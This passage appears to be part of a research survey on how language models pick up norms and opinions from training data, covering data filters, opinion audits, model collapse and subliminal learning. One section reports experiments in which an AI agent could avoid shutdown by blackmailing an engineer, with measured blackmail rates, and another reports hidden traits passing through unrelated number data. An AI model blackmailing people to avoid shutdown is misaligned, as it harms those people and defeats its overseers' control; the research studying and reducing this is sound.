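Number habits do not explain everything. Liu and colleagues had pairs of models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 ordinary questions, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models inherited a slight preference from their teachers, even when the answers were written solutions to mathematics problems. The teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points on average, and the smaller models' scores differed by 2 to 6 points. Text that never mentioned the teachers' opinions evidently still passed on a little of them.

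### Learning which source to believe

The views in the opinion mixtures were not attributed to anyone. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of sources after training, with prompts that said most people gave the opposite answer, said most researchers did, or mentioned that answer without a source. Models first trained on an even mixture switched 9% to 24% of their answers, compared with 1% to 9% for models that had started with a clear preference. These figures are averages over all three prompts, so they cannot separate conformity from deference to researchers. They also do not show whether a model gives a source more weight while it is learning.

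Testing whether a model learns more from some sources than others requires training data that identifies the source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues marked statements with random strings, one reliable and one unreliable. A typical statement was "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" marks the source and "xyz" is an alias. If the mark was the reliable one, the answers to training questions about xyz were true of Cleopatra, for example giving xyz's occupation as queen. The full set covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each. The model absorbed slightly more from new statements with the reliable mark than from those with the unreliable one.

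The new statements came in a second stage of training, which did not reward the model for treating the marks differently. The difference still appeared over 20 repetitions, each with new random marks, and in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles.

They then varied how reliable the marks were. Marks that were right only half the time made no difference, and more reliable marks had more influence. At 95% reliability, the model absorbed false statements with the trusted mark more than true statements with the distrusted one, even though questions and answers in the same training data contradicted the false statements.

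The effect mostly disappeared when the person's name came before the alias. The puzzling result, in which a new mark beat the reliable one, came from a test that asked directly whom an alias stood for. In that test, the model may have learned to discount the bad source without learning to favour the good one. The reliable mark did better when the researchers combined both stages into one.

These results resemble copying people who have been right before more than they resemble prestige bias, because the reliable source gained its influence by helping the model predict other text. A test of prestige would need two equally accurate sources, one of which is cited and praised more in other texts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a somewhat closer experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), which put a fixed string in front of documents about subjects that came up often. The model then answered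 questions about those documents better, but the string marked how often the corpus repeated a subject rather than how much anyone admired a source.

For norms, accuracy may be hard to separate from popularity. Other text can reveal that xyz was not Cleopatra. It cannot show in the same way that people ought to tip, though it can show whether other writers state the same rule. A source whose rules match those of most other writers would help a model predict more text, so a model that learns to rely on useful sources could come to favor those that state majority norms. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread misconceptions and biases could look like consistent support.

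### Teaching a norm through descriptions, reasons and stories

Developers who want a model to follow a norm can add text about it to the training data rather than rely on how often people already write about it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI increased misbehaviour in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

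This is evidence that the frequency of a description in pretraining can affect a model's behavior, and not only its statements about the subject. In Bicchieri's terms, descriptions of what AI systems usually do resemble empirical expectations, although the experiment does not show that the models had expectations. The experiment also concerns an unusual kind of norm, since the text describes the kind of system that is learning from it. The effect might not extend to text about human behavior, such as stories about people who queue.

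In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of teaching norms to Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their main tests made the model an autonomous agent in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a harmful action in 22% of cases, averaged over three such dilemmas. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15%.

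They then produced new examples with an instruction that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but now it explained why. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. Conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set. Training on these conversations also led to better results in a broader audit of the model's behaviour, although the model itself never faced a dilemma in them.

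The theory of iterated learning suggests why reasons might help. A learner that sees only refusals can infer a narrow rule against sabotage and blackmail in stories of this kind, or a broad rule against harming people to reach a goal. Both rules predict the examples equally well, so more refusals do not help it choose between them. An explanation that mentions deception or other people's rights is more likely under the broad rule. But the reasons have to be good. In a final step, Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out this step, the rate was 19%, almost as high as without any training.

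Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. In another comparison, training on both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Some documents described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, some what Claude tends to do, and some what Claude prefers. This resembles the distinction between what others expect, what is usual and what someone personally favours. All three kinds taught the constitution's content better than question-and-answer versions of the same material.

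Kutasov and colleagues tested whether models could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, and found that models that recalled it better also tended to blackmail less. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning. But the norms remained partly tied to a character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a different name, and trained models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

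These experiments changed the content of the training text, and often its amount, so they provide no estimate of the exponent. But they show that the number of examples supporting a norm poorly predicts how widely a model will apply it. Training on ten thousand correct decisions had less effect than training on a smaller amount of well-argued advice. The evidence comes from one company's models and tests, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why the methods work.

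In a later Anthropic assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update*, however, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had earlier seen poor generalisation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas similar to the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included the newer methods.

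## Audits of training data and of the opinions models express

In a training experiment, researchers decide how common each view is in the data. In a commercial model's corpus, that depends on which web pages a crawler collects and which of them the developers keep. Audits of training data measure the effects of this collection and filtering, while audits of models compare the models' answers with people's answers to opinion polls.

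### How a quality filter scores a page

Much of the web is boilerplate, computer code or pornography, so developers discard most of what a crawler collects. They often do this with a quality filter, a program that scores each page by its resemblance to text they consider good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, from its published description. They took reference text from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on the discussion site Reddit, added an equal amount of unfiltered web text, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. Its score for a page is

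log-odds(reference text) = b + Σ w(i) x(i)

Here x(i) measures how often phrase i appears on the page, w(i) is the weight the phrase gets in training, and b is a constant. Phrases that are more common in the reference text get higher weights. The formula does not measure the page's accuracy.

For two competing views, a filter works like a content bias. If it keeps a fraction k(A) of the pages that favour A and k(B) of those that favour B, the log-odds of A in the corpus change by

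s = log(k(A)/k(B))

A filter that keeps 30% of the pages supporting view A and 20% of those supporting view B has an s of 0.41, and it raises A's share of the pages from 10% to 14%.

### What the early filters favoured

Gururangan and colleagues applied their filter to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Larger schools and those in richer, better-educated and more urban areas had higher average scores. Doubling local house prices added only 1 percentage point to the average score, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. But the combined effect was larger. A school in a fully urban county would score about 12 points higher than one in a fully rural county if its area also had a 50-point higher share of adults with a degree and homes that cost four times as much.

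The social and school characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic had larger effects on individual articles. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. The comparison of schools did not control for topic, so part of the gap may come from what students in different places write about. The filter also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets.

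*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested six quality filters and four language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality filters that used a trained model, but there was no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores. Individuals' pages also did better than organisations' pages, which the researchers had not expected.

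Topic again mattered more. If developers kept only the tenth of pages that the GPT-3-style filter scored highest, 27% of the pages from news and media sites would survive. A topic kept at that rate would grow from 2% of the pages to 5.4%, which corresponds to an s of about 1. By contrast, a widely used set of hand-written rules removed 26% of individuals' pages and 28% of organisations' pages, a difference that corresponds to an s of only 0.03. One filter meant to keep English text removed pages associated with East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe, partly because some pages combined English with another language.

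### Filters in current corpora

Developers have since changed both the reference text and how they use the scores. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, the language model Llama-3-70B rated sample pages for educational value, and developers trained a smaller classifier to reproduce the ratings. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), filtering with this classifier keeps 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes another filter, from the DCLM project, that was trained on synthetic instructions for chatbots and Reddit answers with many votes.

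Some developers now vary how often a page appears in the training data, rather than only keeping or dropping it. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorts pages into 24 topics, drops the lowest-scoring 40% within each and repeats the best pages up to seven times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scheme with twenty quality tiers. Sorting by topic first should prevent a filter from favouring politics over food. But each copy of a page counts in pretraining, so a view found only in the top tier could gain up to 1.9 in log-odds over one whose pages appear once.

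Newer measurements of social skew concern dialect more than income. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared how 16 filters treat African American Language and the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen scored African American Language lower. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, so formal reference text does not always produce this skew. The researchers also classified 0.03% of documents in the FineWeb corpus as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb.

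That is about a thirtieth of the original share, but the dialect classifier was unreliable. The filter comparison used texts that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language. In another corpus, annotators who speak the dialect found its features in fewer than a third of texts with such ratings. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. Dialect is also only an indirect measure of norms, since people who speak different dialects may share the same norms about, for example, tipping.

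The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still cites the 2022 school-newspaper study for the skew towards wealthy, educated and urban areas. The study's exact figures should not be applied to today's filters, which are trained on different text.

Developers use separate filters to remove harmful text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four of them on English web text. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, one filter, a list of sexual words, caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because these rates cover only flagged sentences, they do not give either group's overall chance of removal. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they saw, but their sample deliberately included many cases on which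 the automated systems disagreed.

Filtering training data with a word list may remove text from both supporters and opponents of a norm, because both use the same words. Each side's share then stays the same, but less text about the question remains, so a view is more likely to be lost through drift. If a list removes three quarters of the text on a topic, a view needs four times its previous share to have the same chance of appearing at all.

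### Whether filtering is a form of prestige bias

Developers come close to prestige bias when they pick reference text by counting Reddit votes. Common Crawl, whose archive supplies much of the text for pretraining, comes even closer. Its crawler gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality (Ostendorff, 2026, *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*), meaning sites that many others link to, directly or through a few steps.

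Quality filters, which score individual pages, fit the idea less well because they generally use only a page's text. Ostendorff compared centrality with the scores of ten filters on about 530,000 sites. For the DCLM filter, the correlation was −0.08 across all sites and 0.06 among English ones. At least by this measure of attention, the sites that others link to most are hardly more likely to pass.

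Filters respond to prestigious style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information unchanged. Average scores rose on all three filters they tested, including from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5 on the FineWeb-Edu filter. Depending on the filter, about 5% to 7% of pages passed the usual threshold only after rewriting. The model may have altered some content by mistake, but the result is hard to explain if the filters measured only educational value.

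Developers apply prestige bias when they choose what counts as good text, and the filter then favors certain styles and topics in everyone else's writing. This can help a minority view if its supporters, even unknown ones, write like encyclopedia editors. The filter may also exclude text by a respected person who writes casually.

### Turning answers into a score

The usual way to compare a model's opinions with people's comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys and read off the probability of each answer letter. For questions with N ordered options, the alignment score is the average over questions of

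1 − W/(N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability times the number of options it crosses. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose that 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four options of a question. A model that always gives the most popular answer has a W of 1 and a score of 0.67. A model that gives each option 25% of the time has a W of 0.5 and a score of 0.83, although its answers contain no information about what people think. The score penalises a model for leaving out minority answers, but because it rewards spread, a high score does not necessarily show that a model reflects people's opinions.

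In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked a version of Olmo 3, without naming a country, what percentage of people would choose each answer in the World Values Survey. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia matched the model's estimates second best, although the training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so they resembled the model's fairly even estimates.

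### Answering as a person and describing a population

A model can match a survey by answering many times as different people, or by stating the percentages directly. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 59 economics questions from a Pew Research Center survey. It used three base models, which have had no post-training, and their post-trained versions. In the first task, models answered interview questions in their own words, and another model assigned the replies to the survey's options. The table gives the average W, where lower values mean a better match.

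| Model | Individual answers, base | Individual answers, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Equal percentages for every option | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In every pair, the base model was better than the post-trained model at answering as individuals. Two of the three post-trained models did worse than a guess that gave every answer an equal percentage. Low temperature cannot explain the uniformity of the post-trained models' answers, because the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 1.5, which flattens the distribution. When asked for percentages, however, post-trained models usually did better than base models.

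The models also differed in how they represented groups such as Democrats and Protestants. Differences between groups were about 70% as large as in the survey for base models, and about twice as large as in the survey for post-trained models. If pretraining made models conform to the majority within each group, base models should have exaggerated these differences. They understated them instead, which suggests that post-training is responsible for much of the stereotyping, at least on economic questions. Some of the mismatch with the survey may reflect changes in opinion, since the survey dates from 2019 and the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, but such changes would affect both the base and post-trained versions of a model.

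Liu, Kaneko and Chu found a similar gap within single post-trained models. They prompted three models to answer the World Values Survey as a typical member of a given country, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters with the percentages they generated as text. The generated percentages had alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the letter probabilities. The two methods also gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions.

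The stated percentages did better because their spread was closer to that of human answers. On a scale where 1 means all options are equally likely, human answers averaged 0.77, stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and answer probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. On a question with two options, these figures would mean that the less common answer gets 22% among humans but only 2.5% to 11% in the model's answer probabilities.

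This is weaker evidence of conformity than it appears, because a model told to answer as a typical member of a country should concentrate its probability on the typical answer. The stated percentages do show that a model can retain information about minority opinion that its answers leave out. Users may therefore learn about a minority view if they ask what share of people hold it, but not if they ask the model for an opinion.

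### Minority opinions in summaries

When a model summarises a public consultation, the opinions are in the prompt, whereas in a survey test they have to come from training. A view missing from the summary therefore cannot be blamed on its absence from the training corpus. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models this way. In its study of minority opinions, the models summarised 1,000 American participants' comments on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, then scored from 0 to 1 how well a summary represented each comment.

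Participants who thought that most Americans disagreed with them got lower scores. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also identified minorities by looking for comments whose meaning was unusual compared with others on the same side or topic. With this method, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

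The two methods identified largely different people. Some participants who felt alone in their view had written fairly ordinary comments, often with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Others linked tariffs to conversations about race without realising how unusual that was. Hesitant or unusual comments may be harder for anyone to summarise, but the study did not compare the models with human summarisers.

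A gap in these scores does not show conformity either. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support would still give less space to rare views, and their supporters would find less of their own opinions in it. To estimate a conformity exponent, researchers would need to compare each view's share of the comments with its share of the summary.

### What reward models favour

During post-training, reward models score each possible answer in place of human raters. The content bias s is the difference between two answers' rewards, divided by the penalty weight β, so researchers can measure part of that bias from a reward model before anyone uses it to train a chatbot.

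Elle (2025) audited seven open reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Elle gave each model survey questions paired with each possible answer, converted the rewards into percentages and compared these with the opinions of 60 American demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups tended to fall in a similar order when ranked by how closely each model matched them, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched Southerners with less formal education best. Prompts that asked for a particular group's preferences did not reliably remove the bias.

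The ranking may partly reflect the same weakness as Mongolia's. Groups with more extreme ideologies ranked low, and if their answers are more concentrated on a few options, any model that spreads its percentages fairly evenly across the options would match them poorly.

If training includes the penalty, the outcome depends on the size of the differences between rewards as well as on how the answers rank. Elle argues instead that reward models with the same ranking lead to the same outcome. Its conversion of rewards into percentages assumes ideal training, a model that starts with equal probabilities, and a β of 1. If a reward model appears to favour A by 60% to 40% under those assumptions, the same rewards at β = 0.1 would turn an even split into 98% for A. A reward model can therefore look representative in an audit and still produce a chatbot that almost always gives the majority answer.

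### Why audits cannot identify the cause

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared models' opinions with the text that trained them. They sampled the training data of three open model families and measured how far it supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, from welfare to migration. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The stances in the data correlated with those of the models at 0.88 on average, and most base models showed the pattern before any post-training.

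This fits the idea that models absorb views common in their training text, but Ceron and colleagues stress that it is an association. The stances in the pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's opinions would match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own training data.

Researchers also cannot use a high correlation to tell faithful copying from conformity. Suppose that views with shares of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% in the training text make up 16%, 31%, 50%, 69% and 84% of a model's answers. This pattern is conformity with an exponent of 2, but the correlation is still 0.999. Researchers need to compare the sizes of the shares as well as their order. To learn whether the text causes the answers, they also need to change the text, as in the experiments that varied opinion proportions.

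Comparing a base model with its post-trained version comes closer to a causal test, because both had the same pretraining. But post-training has several stages, and Grief-Albert and colleagues do not establish which one reduces the variety of answers. The effect of filtering is even harder to isolate, because a base model's answers already reflect the filtered corpus. Measuring its effect on opinions would require training otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered data.

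### Whether survey answers measure norms

Multiple-choice tests of models can be unreliable because answers can change when researchers reorder or relabel the options, and some models refuse to answer or contradict themselves. Auditors have found ways to reduce these problems. Ceron and colleagues, for example, combined six versions of every statement with twelve sets of instructions and sampled each combination 30 times. Grief-Albert and colleagues let models reply freely instead of choosing a letter, though results from letters also supported their main findings. The comparison between base and post-trained models therefore does not depend on one way of asking.

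A more serious difficulty is that a survey question about an opinion, such as a view on taxes, does not measure a norm, which depends on what people expect others to do or approve of. A model also may not act on its survey answer when it drafts a letter or advises a user. Stated percentages come closer to measuring norms because they describe what other people think, and readers' beliefs about that can sustain or weaken a norm. Auditors could ask models how many people follow a rule and how many disapprove of breaking it, then check whether the models' advice follows the same rule.

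## Experiments that retrain models on their own output

A 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made model collapse widely known. They trained each language model on text generated by the previous one. Rare forms disappeared first, and repeated phrases appeared within ten generations.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) gives two causes of collapse. One is drift, since a finite sample of text can miss a rare form. The other is that models fit their training text imperfectly, and their errors may favour the same forms every time. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes retraining as a random walk and finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse, much as a copying bias gives drift a direction.

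In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) retrained a model on its own output, using logic expressions because a program can check whether they are correct. The output stayed correct but grew less diverse, and fresh data slowed the loss of diversity without stopping it.

### Keeping the original data

In the original design, each generation's output replaced the previous training text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead kept the human data and added every generation's output to it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), this prevented collapse in several kinds of model, including language models.

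A minority view could still become rarer under this design. If every generation adds as much text as there was at the start, the human share falls to 1/(n + 1) after n generations. In the earlier example, 20% of human texts favoured view A and models sampled at T = 0.7. With the old data kept, A would make up about 5% of the fourth model's output instead of 0.3%, but only 2.4% of the tenth model's. It would keep falling because nobody adds new human text. Preventing collapse here means keeping the model's errors within bounds, and a minority view can slowly disappear even when they are.

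Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Guo and colleagues note that Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in use. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the same work for the argument that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training.

### When the same random numbers return

Some of the fastest collapses may come from the software that generates the text. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, examined vLLM, a program that runs language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number x for each candidate and picks the candidate with the largest ratio of probability to x. If a token has probability p, its chance of winning with a given x is

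e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

Averaged over all values of x, this chance is exactly p. But a token with a probability of 10% and a very low draw of 0.05 wins 64% of the time. If researchers use the same seed (the starting value for the random numbers) for a whole batch of texts, every text gets the same draws, so the same token wins in many of them. Training on those texts makes the token more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the token gets the same low draw again, and if its probability has risen to 30%, it now wins 89% of the time.

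Liu and Han retrained one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, for three generations in this way. The share of distinct four-word sequences in its output fell from 98% to 15%, and one phrase ended up in nearly every text. The share was still 95% when each generation used a new shared seed, and it stayed above 99% when each text had its own seed. The rapid loss also did not occur at a temperature of 0.7.

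Drift is normally random because chance favours different phrases in each generation. When the same accident of sampling recurs in every generation, it acts like a content bias towards whatever phrase the random numbers happened to favour. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in one published study of model collapse, but did not establish how much it affected the results or check which other fast collapses it caused.

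With separate seeds, five of the eight models tested drifted slowly. The other three produced incoherent text within three generations, but their output still scored as diverse because no two texts were alike. Counting distinct phrases is therefore not enough to show whether a chain has preserved anything worth keeping.

### Many models, one direction

Models trained on web text also learn from other models' output. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) had eight small models write into a shared pool and then retrained each on the whole pool, for five generations. All eight drifted in the same direction. When they contributed equally, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, although no model began repeating itself.

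The one-to-many formula predicts that a source supplying most of the text will pull the others towards it. But even when one model, Phi-2, wrote 90% of the pool, the other models' writing did not end up closer to Phi-2's than it did with equal shares. They mostly drifted more slowly, and after five generations were about two and a half generations behind. This looks more like movement towards a shared attractor than copying a dominant source. The result concerns style, such as the use of articles, and a supplier's opinions might spread differently.

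Human text slowed the drift but didn't change its direction. In one run where Phi-2 wrote half of the model-generated text, replacing a quarter of the pool with human text had delayed the drift by 0.7 generations after five generations, and replacing half had delayed it by 1.7. Five generations are too few to tell whether human text only delays the drift or eventually stops it, as the copying formula predicts for a minority view.

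### Which parts of a language disappear first

Guo and colleagues used cultural evolution theory to predict what a language would lose and in what order. They retrained two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, for ten generations. The chain began with 50,000 passages of human text. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. No model inherited its predecessor's weights, so changes could pass between generations only through the text. They ran each condition five times. The figures below are for LLaMA-2, and Mistral gave similar results.

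Guo and colleagues first tracked 50 grammatical constructions, from simple sentences such as "Anna read the letter" to clefts such as "It was Anna who read the letter". They measured variety by entropy, which is highest when a text uses many constructions equally often. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of constructions had kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most common quarter had kept 88%. The software that identified constructions was less reliable for rare ones, but the researchers estimate that correcting for this would raise the 32% only to about 39%.

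Any theory of sampling predicts that rare forms disappear first. Guo and colleagues predicted more specifically that losses would be linear in the logarithm of frequency, as in earlier research on how people regularise language. The line fitted well (R² = 0.94), and its slope of −8.0 was close to the human slope of −7.2. The human figures came from published data, not a parallel experiment.

They also predicted that constructions that depend on the wider conversation would disappear before basic sentence patterns. On average, clefts and similar constructions kept at least half of their entropy until generation 4.2, passives and comparatives until 6.1, and basic patterns until 8.7. But more common constructions also lasted longer (correlation 0.73), so frequency may partly explain this order.

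Irregular verbs are better evidence of a prior. In a test set of English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%, and regular forms also became more common in German and Turkish. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" lasted until the tenth. Conformity alone would have preserved "wrung", which human writers use far more often than "wringed". The models must also have been biased toward regular patterns, which is a content bias or, in the language of iterated learning, part of the prior.

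The results at different temperatures support this interpretation. Regular forms rose to 81% at T = 1, where temperature adds no conformity, and to 92% at T = 0.5. A setting that discards the least likely tokens may explain some of the change at T = 1, but it would normally remove "wringed" rather than "wrung".

One of the confirmed predictions is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues predicted that the Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply word frequency falls from common words to rarer ones, would decrease as the language narrowed, and it fell from 1.07 to 0.82. But a lower exponent means a flatter curve, whereas raising every word's frequency to the power a would multiply the exponent by a, making the curve steeper when a is greater than 1. The drop in vocabulary from about 28,400 to 14,200 words is clearer evidence of narrowing.

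### Why compositionality rose before it fell

Guo and colleagues consider only one of their five predictions to be unique to the theory. That prediction concerns compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" describe the same kind of event with the same structure. They measure compositionality by correlating differences in meaning with differences in form.

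In experiments with people, languages that learners pass on without having to communicate become too simple to be useful, with one form covering many meanings. If learners also have to communicate, the languages become systematic and stay expressive. Guo and colleagues therefore expected compositionality to rise at first, as retraining made the language more regular, and then to fall as it lost useful distinctions. They thought ordinary statistical loss would only make compositionality decline.

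Compositionality rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. To test whether the rise came only from removing irregularities in human text, the researchers also started a chain from artificial text with completely regular grammar. Compositionality in that chain rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The 0.02 rise is weak evidence, since the final scores of the five runs in the main experiment varied by 0.04, from 0.29 to 0.33.

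They also compared two ways of discarding 30% of the passages in each generation. The first discarded passages at random. The second, a stand-in for the need to communicate, used a larger model to keep the passages that scored best for answering questions, consistency and summarisation.

| Measure | Human text at the start | No filter, generation 10 | Random filter, generation 10 | Quality filter, generation 10 |
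|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on a test of new word combinations | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Regular forms in the verb test | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |

The random filter made almost no difference, so the quality filter's benefit did not come simply from discarding text. Using a judge from a different model family gave nearly the same compositionality, 0.47. This is stronger evidence than the initial rise, and it agrees with Riis's result that an outside standard can preserve structure. But the filter only kept passages that a model rated as useful. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it was not a conversation partner, and that combining three scores hides which mattered.

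They also acknowledge that they tested constructions and compositionality only in English and used only 7-billion-parameter models. They describe the link between retraining and iterated learning as a structural correspondence, because nobody has established when this kind of fine-tuning behaves like Bayesian learning.

### Self-training and the prior

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already used iterated learning to explain how slight biases grow when models learn from generated examples. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the argument depends mainly on a model behaving approximately like a Bayesian learner when it learns from examples in its prompt. If it does, Griffiths and Kalish's result applies, and the chain moves steadily towards the prior.

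That steady amplification seems to conflict with a measure that rises and then falls. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the method of learning. Ren and colleagues put examples in the prompt and left the weights fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and may briefly make a language more systematic as it moves toward the prior.

But a chain can move steadily towards its prior while one measure rises and then falls. Suppose a language can be messy, systematic or so simple that it is useless. In each generation, a quarter of the messy languages become systematic and a tenth of the systematic ones become useless. If all languages start out messy, the systematic share reaches 59% after six generations and drops to 20% after twenty, even though the messy share only falls and the useless share only rises. The rise and fall that Guo and colleagues found therefore need not contradict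 Ren and colleagues. It is also less distinctive evidence for the theory than they suggest, since a simple two-step process like this one can produce the same pattern.

In this design, every generation starts again from the original model, so each learner's "prior" includes all the language and norms that model learned from human text. A chain that began with text favouring an unusual norm might drift back towards the norms the original model had learned. Models pretrained from scratch on machine text in each generation would not have this protection.

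### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The copying formulas assume that learners can see the variant they copy. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an exception they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then used those numbers to fine-tune a student built on the same base model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than before, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned animals.

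Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, investigated when subliminal learning happens. They used 10,000 number sequences for each training set and removed any that contained other text. LoRA is an efficient form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices. A setting called the rank limits how complex a change these matrices can make. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

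The effect also depended on the prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50% of answers when the test used the same introductory prompt as the training, and in 13% without that prompt. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found a stronger and more consistent effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them, so the same explanation may not apply.

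The effect is a problem for the theory even if it is rare. None of the training texts favour wolves, and the formulas predict that a view that starts at zero stays at zero. But the student learns a pattern in the numbers, and this also changes its preference among animals because the same weights influence both. To predict this, the theory would have to specify which visible patterns go with which dispositions in a particular base model. The risk would not show up in a count of the opinions in a corpus, and it might remain even if every text about a norm were deleted.

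Acquiring a preference for wolves from a list of numbers has no obvious human equivalent, although people can pick up more than they notice. The closest result from the opinion experiments is that smaller models inherited a slight preference from their teachers' solutions to mathematics problems. For now, subliminal learning is a reason to measure a model's behaviour as well as the text it learns from. The effect is fragile in open models, so it probably doesn't explain most of the norms that models express.

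### Gender bias over repeated retraining

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured a social bias directly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions equally, then retrained it for five rounds on biographies it had written. The model produced these biographies either by continuing the openings of human ones or by writing new ones after seeing three human examples. They either started each round from an earlier model or carried the changed weights forward.

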